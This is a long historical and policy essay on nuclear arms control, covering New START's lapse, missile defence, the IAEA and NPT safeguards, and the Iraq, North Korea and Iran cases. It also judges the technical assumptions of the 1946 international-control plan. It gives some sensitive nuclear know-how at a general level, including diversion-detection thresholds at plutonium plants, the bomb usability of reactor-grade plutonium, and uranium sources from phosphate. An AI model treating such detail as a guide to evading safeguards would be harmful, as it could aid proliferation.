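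Their estimates are strong evidence that silos give much less protection than they did in the 1960s, but weaker evidence that a first strike would succeed. Russia could launch its missiles on warning or disperse its mobile launchers, and an American president would have to trust a plan that nobody could test as a whole. One surviving Russian submarine could destroy dozens of cities. But Russian planners may reasonably fear the combination of accurate missiles and better defences, even if American leaders do not intend to strike first.

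New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to extend them. President Donald Trump said he preferred that experts work on a new, modernized treaty, while Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

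The United States meanwhile adopted a much more ambitious aim for missile defence. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a shield against missiles from any enemy, including major nuclear powers, with interceptors in space, which the 1972 treaty would have banned. In May he said the project, by then called Golden Dome, would cost 175 billion dollars and be ready in about three years. That month the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between 161 and 542 billion dollars over twenty years. Russia has thousands of warheads and can add more or deploy decoys.

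China would have more reason than Russia to worry about a partial shield, because it has fewer warheads that could survive a first strike. It has been expanding its arsenal quickly and building hundreds of new silos. The United States has wanted China to join future limits, but China has refused while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

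## The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the American and Soviet arsenals but could not stop other countries from building bombs. To limit the number of nuclear-armed states, governments came to depend on the nonproliferation regime, which consists of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections, export controls and alliance guarantees. The regime is a partial form of centralized security. A single body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks nuclear material in most of the world, but it does not own the plants, and five states may lawfully keep their bombs. Governments assembled the regime piece by piece, beginning four years after the UN talks on full international control stopped.

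### Eisenhower's bank

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower Library, 1953), President Eisenhower said the American nuclear monopoly was over. He expected knowledge of nuclear weapons to reach other nations, "possibly all others", and said that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

Eisenhower's proposal was much smaller than the Baruch Plan. The governments principally involved would hand over some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electric power. He thought this "bank" could start small and avoid the suspicions that worldwide inspection would arouse, since the agency would only have to measure the material it received.

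Eisenhower also hoped that deposits would begin to shrink the stockpiles. This would happen only if governments gave up material faster than they made it, and the United States was then greatly expanding its production. In his diary that month, he noted that the Americans could give two or three times as much as the Russians and still improve their relative position. Molotov raised a different objection in 1954, correctly warning that reactors supplied under the plan would produce plutonium that could be used in bombs.

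Delegates agreed on the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) in October 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. Some of its provisions resemble the plans of 1946. The Agency may acquire or build its own plants if those available to it are inadequate. It must spread its stores of fissile material so that no country or region holds a large amount, much like the balance Barnard and colleagues wanted. Its Board of Governors decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The Soviet Union could accept this because the Board's strongest step against a violator is to report it to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

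However, the IAEA's founders gave it no general right to inspect. Its safeguards covered only what it supplied or supervised and what governments asked it to cover, and it had to respect the sovereign rights of states. The agency's bank of nuclear material never became important, because governments preferred to sell or give reactors and fuel directly to the countries they wanted as customers or friends. Canada built a research reactor for India and the United States supplied heavy water for it, in return for promises of peaceful use. India took plutonium from that reactor for its first nuclear test in May 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

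### The bargain of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. By the 1960s both had large nuclear arsenals and wanted other countries to have none. Soviet leaders were especially anxious about West Germany. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970.

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, and France and China did not join until 1992.

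| Article | States with weapons | States without weapons |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give weapons to anyone or help states without them to make them | Must not make or receive weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | Need not accept inspection | Must accept the Agency's safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Must help to share peaceful technology | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy |
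| V | Must share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | May receive those benefits |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Share the duty to negotiate |
| X | May withdraw with three months' notice | May withdraw with three months' notice |

Article III also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply there. Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, is obsolete because nobody found a good use for them. Article VI sets no date for disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons thereby gave up most of their leverage over the states that had them.

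The US Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Application of Safeguards in the United States* (1977) records that Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the treaty's unequal inspections in 1967. They feared that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not those of their competitors. The United States responded by offering to open some of its own civil plants to inspection, under an agreement that took effect in 1980. This was a commercial concession that did not improve anyone's security, since the United States could still make bombs elsewhere.

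Article IV is the treaty's sharpest break with the Baruch Plan of 1946. As Williams points out, a national enrichment plant would itself have been a violation under that plan. Under the treaty, the same plant is legal if its owner declares it and uses it peacefully, so inspectors have to watch what happens inside it. Article X adds a legal route to breakout, because a state can build enrichment plants under inspection and then give notice of withdrawal.

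### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons first gives the Agency a list of all its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Plant operators measure what enters and leaves and keep accounts. Inspectors compare the accounts with the state's reports, weigh and sample material, and fit seals and cameras so they can tell whether anyone has moved it between visits.

IAEA safeguards are meant to detect in time the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the amount from which the Agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. The Agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). These figures allow for losses in manufacture. Some critics think they are too high, and the US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for one device.

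How quickly the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a diversion depends on how long the material would take to turn into a weapon. The Agency assumes seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. It therefore aims to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Barnard and colleagues had wanted at least a year of warning after a seizure. A state that has lawfully accumulated separated plutonium could cut that warning to weeks, and might finish a bomb before the monthly check.

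Accounting works well when the material comes in pieces that inspectors can count, such as the sealed fuel assemblies of a power reactor. It is much harder in a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid. Inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements, the difference between recorded and measured plutonium would be zero unless someone had taken some. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the standard error of the annual balance is 1 percent, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors must ignore any apparent loss below about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kilograms. They would then have a 95 percent chance of noticing a theft only if it reached about 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances with the same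 percentage error would lower that threshold to about 22 kilograms, still nearly three significant quantities. At such plants the Agency has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and inspectors who are always present.

No state is known to have made a bomb from material that inspectors were checking at the time. But a state that wants a bomb has good reason to use material that inspectors do not know about.

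### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. That June, they photographed trucks carrying huge magnets away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The magnets came from machines that separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically, a method that Oak Ridge had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Iraq had spent years on a secret enrichment programme, and some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the Agency did not inspect.

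Iraq's case bore out the 1946 argument that inspection alone would not give security, though not quite for the reason the consultants gave. They had worried that inspectors would fail to recognize a compact new process. Iraq used an old process that needed large buildings and a great deal of electricity, and the inspectors missed it because their job was to check the material that Iraq had declared. A ban on national enrichment plants would not have helped by itself, since nobody had found the plants.

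Before 1992, a state normally had to tell the Agency about a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build one in secret. That year the Board asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. It also confirmed that the Agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, an idea the Soviet Union had proposed in 1947.

The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997, went further. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and its research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A few particles of uranium can show how highly enriched it is. Governments can accept this more easily than the uranium survey of 1946, because nuclear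 plants are few and usually separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces.

About 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and Brazil and Egypt were among the states without one in 2025. The protocol also works best when someone tells the inspectors where to look. In two cases, the first warning came from outside the Agency. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israeli intelligence found a reactor in Syria that Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007.

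### North Korea

In North Korea the inspectors did detect a false declaration. The government joined the treaty in 1985 and allowed inspections in 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The Agency's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the Agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

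The Agency reported the refusal to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty, partly because China opposed sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the agreement collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and claimed it owed only one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

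Other governments therefore had about fourteen years between the first clear evidence of cheating and the first test. They used eight of those years well, through the freeze. But nobody was willing to fight a war over the programme, with Seoul within range of North Korean artillery, and milder pressure was not enough. Barnard and colleagues had assumed that other nations would know how to respond to early warning, but in this case they did not.

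### Iran

Before June 2025 the Agency inspected Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that this uranium was enriched to 60 percent, while a 2015 agreement, from which Trump withdrew in 2018, allowed only 3.67 percent. The stock therefore contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little more than ten significant quantities. It would need further enrichment to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work was already done.

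On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared places. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of the latest report by Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, which describes what happened next. The Agency stopped its checks and withdrew its inspectors. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Grossi insisted that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, and the IAEA (2025) recorded in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The following day, after the Board passed another resolution, Iran declared the Cairo arrangement void.

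A second war began on 28 February 2026, and its most intense fighting wound down in April. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Two months later Grossi reported that the Agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Nobody can check whether Iran has diverted any. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but never let anyone inspect it. The Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) described the United States, Britain, France and Germany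 accusing Tehran of "stonewalling" at the Board's meeting on 19 November. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew were operating, so Iran probably cannot enrich uranium as fast as it could in early 2025. They also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had and where it was. Advocates of the attacks can argue that inspections would not have stopped Iran from leaving the treaty with enough material for ten bombs. But removing that danger now requires finding the uranium first, and the 1940s proposals to bomb Soviet plants had the same problem of locating the target.

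Iran's complaints match the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which inspections also help an attacker. Iranian officials accuse the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as a cover for the strikes. They also objected when the State Department offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, saying the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. In November 2026 Iran argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. This argument obviously serves Iran's interests, but other governments may notice that Iran admitted inspectors and had its nuclear plants attacked, while North Korea expelled them and built bombs, and its plants have not been attacked.

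### The forecast of 1963 and the count today

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By 1975 China had tested a bomb, Israel had almost certainly built one without admitting it, and India had carried out one test. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the total to nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that the nine countries held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the treaty in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia in the 1990s.

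Most of the countries that could plausibly have acquired nuclear weapons by 1975 were industrial ones such as West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Australia. The treaty was in force for only five of the twelve years before then, and West Germany, Italy and Japan did not ratify it until 1975 or 1976. The main suppliers agreed on joint export rules only after India's test, and those rules would have been a small obstacle anyway to countries that made nuclear equipment themselves. Alliance guarantees and lack of interest must therefore explain most of why so few countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period.

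West Germany and Japan relied on the American threat of retaliation. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and could have built a bomb, but its governments saw little use for one. Neutral Sweden had no formal guarantee and seriously studied building a bomb for more than a decade. It dropped the idea in the 1960s because of cost, opposition at home and doubts about the bomb's military value, and signed the treaty in 1968. A guarantee did not always stop a country from building a bomb, since Britain and France did so while they were American allies.

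The treaty and export controls mattered more afterwards. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops. In 1976, under American pressure, it cancelled the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. Washington could threaten to withdraw support from its ally, other governments could invoke the treaty, and suppliers could refuse to sell such a plant. Export controls delayed Iraq and Libya, which needed foreign equipment, but failed to stop Pakistan. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan bought parts through a network of private firms and later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

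In a 2014 statistical study, Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek a bomb. In another, from 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that ratifying the treaty also made states less likely to seek one, even after they accounted for states with little interest in a bomb being more willing to sign. That adjustment is hard to make well because nobody can directly observe a government's private interest, so the treaty's effect is less certain than its supporters often suggest.

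Alliance guarantees make Article VI harder to fulfil because they rest on the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the United States gave up its weapons, or if its allies stopped believing that it would use them on their behalf, some allies might want their own. In a survey the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2022, 71 percent of South Koreans favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons.

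### Fuel banks and shared plants

Because the treaty permits national enrichment plants, several officials have tried to make them unnecessary. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Agency's director general, proposed putting enrichment and plutonium separation under multinational control. An expert group he appointed reported in 2005 on schemes ranging from guaranteed fuel supplies to jointly owned plants.

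The most visible result is a store of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which the Agency owns. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered 50 million dollars for it in 2006, with the backing of the investor Warren Buffett, and governments contributed more. The Board approved the plan in 2010 and the uranium arrived in 2019. The store holds up to 90 tonnes, about enough for the first core of one large power reactor. A country whose safeguards are in order can buy from the store if its normal supplier cuts it off for non-commercial reasons. No country had publicly drawn on it by 2025.

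The fuel store is closer to Eisenhower's bank than to the Atomic Development Authority, which would have been the only lawful source of fuel. It removes one respectable reason for building an enrichment plant, the fear of losing supplies, but a government can still build one. Several developing countries were wary even of this modest scheme because they suspected richer states would later use it to argue that nobody else needed enrichment technology.

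Shared ownership has its own risks. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany have enriched uranium together since the 1970s through Urenco, and because the three governments watch one another, secret diversion is difficult. But Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project in the early 1970s and took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. In the spring of 2025, American and Iranian negotiators reportedly discussed a regional enrichment consortium with Gulf states as partners, before the June attacks ended the talks.

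### The review conference of 2026

The treaty's members review it about every five years, and all of them must agree to any final document. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward because he saw that the delegates did not agree.

The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping a criticism of Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected plants. Negotiators had already cut much from the draft during four weeks of bargaining, including any mention of North Korea's programme and a direct call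 for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each broke down over a single regional issue, and that future conferences should not focus on such issues. In 2015 the issue was a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022 it was the nuclear power station that Russia had occupied in Ukraine. But Viet said that more than one section of the 2026 text caused difficulties, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) attributed the failure to differing views on disarmament. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Removing the sentence on Iran might have produced a document,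 though probably one with very little substance.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", whereas RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not regard it as a tragedy. The treaty survived the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, which also ended without a final declaration, but its members had never before failed to agree on one three times in a row. A final declaration is not legally binding, so every obligation in the treaty still stands without one.

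Withdrawal from the treaty would do more direct damage. On 23 November 2026 TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quoted the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security commission as saying that members had already drafted and registered withdrawal bills and would pass one quickly once the state's leaders decided to leave. Iran would then have to give three months' notice, after which its safeguards agreement would lapse and the Agency would have no legal right to look for the missing uranium.

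## Which technical assumptions of 1946 held and which failed

Barnard and colleagues hoped to avoid a search for missing uranium, like the later one in Iran, by giving the Atomic Development Authority the ore, the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors. Whether this could have worked depended on facts about geology, physics and industry that nobody fully knew in 1946. They wanted arrangements that would stay valid for a decade or two, so about 1966 is a fair date at which to judge their assumptions. Several had failed by then, but some failures would have harmed the Authority much more than others.

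### Where the uranium was

Barnard and colleagues accepted that uranium is fairly common and that prospectors would find many more deposits. They claimed only that rich ore occurs in a limited number of areas.

In December 1945 Groves, who chaired the Combined Development Trust, had reported on the same question in secret. The American and British governments had set up the Trust to buy up uranium. Groves (1945) estimated that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 percent of the output of existing producers. South Africa had 60 percent of the large low-grade deposits that companies could soon work, and Sweden had the rest. Russia and Argentina held 65 percent of the ore that countries might develop over ten years or more if cost did not matter. Groves concluded that nobody could gain complete commercial and political control of the world's uranium. A world authority with every government's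 consent could have controlled more than a buying agency, but it would have had to deal with the same scattered deposits.

The Soviet Union began with very little uranium. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) describes scattered, low-grade deposits in Central Asia and a count of only 430 tons of available ore in spring 1945. The Red Army then occupied eastern Germany. According to the Historical Association, nobody knew in August 1945 that the mountains of Saxony held the richest uranium deposits in Europe, because all the attention was on the old mine at Jáchymov, across the border in Czechoslovakia. The Saxon mines produced 17.2 tonnes of uranium in 1946, according to a history published by their operator, Wismut. They supplied uranium for the first Soviet bomb and employed about 200,000 people by 1950–51.

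The 1946 claim that rich uranium ore occurs in few places was roughly right, although experts did not know all of them, even in a part of Europe with centuries of mining. Prospectors made large finds in the American West and Ontario in the 1950s, and later in Australia, Niger and Namibia. Kazakhstan now mines about 40 percent of the world's uranium.

A lack of rich ore could limit commercial mining, but it could not stop a government that wanted bombs and was willing to ignore the cost. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) notes that American high-grade ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. The Soviet government made up the difference with labour, much of it forced.

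### The date of the first Soviet bomb

The belief that the Soviet Union lacked ore also led Americans to misjudge when it would build its first bomb. Barnard and colleagues wrote that people generally expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. Opinions outside the board varied even more. War on the Rocks' *Industrial Hubris* reports that Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, and that Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948 that the Soviet Union would have needed at least a decade even with complete blueprints of the Manhattan Project. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarizes a book by the historian Michael Gordin, says the air force was the only institution to get the date right.

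Intelligence analysts had more information than the public, but their forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were not much better. In October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953, and in December 1947 they doubted that one was possible before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave Truman mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

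The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt their estimate of the Soviet atomic program. In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Calcium of this quality is useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts did not believe this, because a project of that size would have needed more ore than they thought the Soviet Union had. By the summer of 1948 they had raised their estimate of Soviet reserves, but they predicted only that the Soviets would build more bombs, not that they would build the first one sooner.

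The error would have mattered during the transition to international control but not once the Authority was running, because its daily work did not depend on an American monopoly. Inspectors who arrive after a country has secretly made fissile material have to work out how much it made, and even an honest government cannot say exactly. In 2012 the United States reported that its records showed about 2.4 tonnes more plutonium than it could find by measurement. At the 8 kilograms that inspectors now count as a significant quantity, that is enough for 300 bombs. In 1949 the Soviet Union had made very little, so any secret reserve would have been tiny. The Authority could have made a reliable start only within a few years, and the board thought it had longer.

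### Denaturing

The board counted on denaturing when it classed large power reactors as safe enough for nations to run. That April, the State Department (1946) released a clarification by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including board members Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas. They wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A state would need a smaller version of the Oak Ridge plants to reverse it, and would probably take one to three years to build one and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If such a plant already existed, the delay would shrink to months. The scientists therefore warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that nobody had such a plant. They also admitted that some denatured materials could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

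Uranium denaturing works much as the scientists described. Most power reactors now burn uranium containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, too little for a bomb. But enriching natural uranium to 5 percent takes about two-thirds of the work of enriching it to 90 percent, so a country that enriches its own reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material. The scientists had assumed that the Authority would own all enrichment plants, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to own them.

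The board also seems to have underestimated a second problem with uranium. Uranium-238, the natural denaturant for uranium-235, turns into plutonium in a reactor. A large power reactor of the usual modern type makes more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The board wanted licensed reactors to produce no new fissile material, so by that standard nearly all of today's power reactors would count as dangerous.

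Plutonium was harder to make unsuitable for bombs. Its denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully compressed and reduce the size of the explosion. In 1962 the United States tested a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium from Britain, underground in Nevada. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* says that the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons.

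The government declassified the result in 1977 but has never said how much plutonium-240 the bomb contained. Jones (2013) notes that the details of the test have caused a great deal of controversy. The Department of Energy defines weapon-grade plutonium as having no more than 7 percent plutonium-240, while the plutonium in spent fuel from a modern power reactor has about 25 percent. If the British plutonium contained only a little more than 7 percent, the test is weaker evidence about modern spent fuel. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency exempts plutonium from safeguards only if at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, a different isotope that gives off a lot of heat. The Agency therefore treats plutonium from power reactors as usable in bombs.

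This failure would have seriously damaged the licensing scheme. The board thought a state that seized a leased power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs, mainly because it had to remove the denaturant. With plutonium, it could skip that step and do only the chemical separation, which might take months. The Authority could have responded by running every large reactor itself, but nations would then have had almost no power industry of their own, and the board had feared that governments would stop supporting such a monopoly.

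### The size of enrichment plants

Barnard and colleagues described the Oak Ridge plants as huge and needing a great deal of power. They thought such plants would probably always be like this, but added that it was "not a law of nature".

Diffusion plants were so large because each step separates the isotopes very slightly. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for about 139 atoms of uranium-238, and bomb-grade uranium has about nine for every one, so the ratio must rise about 1,250-fold. One diffusion stage multiplies it by at most 1.0043. The smallest possible number of stages is therefore:

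ln(1,250) ÷ ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,660

Real diffusion plants need many more stages than this. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast rotor, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.3, the same calculation gives about 27 stages. Modern centrifuges also use about a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs for the same enrichment.

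The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and abandoned them. In 1946 American intelligence learned that German scientists were working on isotope separation at Sukhumi, on the Soviet Black Sea coast. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who worked with the captured scientists there, brought a light, simple centrifuge design back to the West in 1956. By 1960 the American government was worried enough that it persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to make their centrifuge research secret.

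The Authority would not have needed a new rule for centrifuges, because the board had already listed enrichment "by any methods now known to us" as dangerous work. But it would have had a harder time finding violations. Iran built a hall for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain near Qom, which the United States, Britain and France revealed in 2009. Large plants were not always easy to find either. The CIA's *NIE 11-3A-54* (1954) called ignorance of Soviet capacity to separate isotopes one of the most serious gaps in American intelligence, when the Soviets were using big diffusion plants.

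### Fusion

The board wrote that enormous heat and gravity keep fusion going in the sun, and that people could not maintain such reactions on earth "for the foreseeable future". Six and a half years later the United States exploded its first full thermonuclear device. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion fuel nine months after that, in August 1953, according to a CIA history quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

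The board was right about fusion power, which still supplies no electricity, but wrong if its statement also covered bombs. Oppenheimer knew that Los Alamos had considered a fusion bomb, so the board may have meant only steady reactions or been unwilling to discuss a secret weapon.

The error would have done little harm to the Authority's rules, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so control of fissile material covers both weapons. But the hydrogen bomb made a mistake by the Authority much more dangerous. A few hidden bombs might not have decided a war in 1946, by Franck and colleagues' estimate, but after 1952 a state might do terrible damage with a few hidden hydrogen bombs.

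### Checking from outside

Nearly everyone in 1946 thought control required foreigners on the ground. Time quoted Groves telling a Senate committee that inspectors had to be able to "go everywhere" and into every man's house. The board's plan required less access, but its geologists would still have had to enter every country.

American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from outside the country three years later, using what the National Security Archive calls an interim surveillance network. In August 1960 an American Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. American agencies also estimated Soviet plutonium production from krypton-85, a gas that escapes when workers dissolve reactor fuel. By the mid-1960s, then, a government could count missile sites, find reactors and detect most tests without sending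 anyone across the border.

The board's assumption failed for tests, reactors and missiles but largely held for enrichment, because satellites cannot measure how highly uranium is enriched or observe a centrifuge hall inside a mountain.

Photography from aircraft and satellites would have helped the Authority more than it helps the Agency today. Under the board's plan only the Authority could mine uranium, so a photograph of any other uranium mine would have been evidence of a violation, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows such mines. Photographs would also have let the Authority send fewer geologists into the Soviet Union, and those visits were the part of the plan that Moscow was least likely to accept. But good pictures were not available until July 1956, ten years after the talks began, when U-2 aircraft first photographed the Soviet Union. The aircraft had to enter Soviet airspace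 to do it. Satellites followed in 1960.

### What the Authority could have changed

The board told the Authority to do its own research and to keep revising which work it classed as safe and which as dangerous. The table shows how much this flexibility could have helped with each assumption.

| Assumption of 1946 | What happened | Could the Authority have adapted? |
|---|---|---|
| Rich uranium ore occurs in few places | Roughly true, but states could use poor ore | Only partly, because it could not own every poor deposit |
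| The American monopoly would last five to twenty years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 | Yes, if it had started before large secret stocks existed |
| Denaturing makes power reactors fairly safe | Useful for uranium if nations have no enrichment plants, weak for plutonium | Yes, by running nearly all large reactors, at a high political cost |
| Enrichment plants are huge | Centrifuges made them small by the 1960s | The ban would still apply, but violations would be harder to find |
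| Fusion on earth is not foreseeable | Fusion bomb in 1952, still no fusion power | Yes, because a fusion bomb needs fissile material |
| Checking compliance requires entry | Partly false after 1960 | Yes, and the change would have helped it |

The Authority's ability to redraw the line in practice depended on who had to agree. Barnard and colleagues expected some changes to need the approval of individual nations and others the approval of a body such as the Security Council, while the Authority could make the rest itself. They did not say which changes belonged in which group. For example, the Authority might have licensed fifty national power reactors by 1962 and then learned that their plutonium could make bombs. If the Security Council had to approve the reclassification, a permanent member with a large power industry could have vetoed it. The Authority's flexibility would have been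 most useful while there were few reactors to take back.

The Authority's research could also have spread knowledge of weapons. To find out whether denatured plutonium would explode, the Authority would probably have had to test it, as the Americans did in 1962. Its staff would have come from many countries and eventually gone home, taking with them what they had learned about making better bombs.

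Uranium ownership is the hardest case because most of the other protections depended on it. If the Authority had all the uranium, a secret centrifuge plant would have nothing to enrich and a hydrogen bomb would have no trigger. The board's rule that any other mine was illegal worked only if uranium came solely from mines dug for it. Groves's 1945 list already contained exceptions. South African miners were digging uranium-bearing rock for gold, and a Swedish company was processing uranium-bearing shale for oil. Phosphate rock, mined for fertilizer, often contains around 100 grams of uranium per tonne, so a plant that processes a million tonnes a year handles about 100 tonnes of uranium. Iraq recovered uranium from a phosphate plant in the 1980s.

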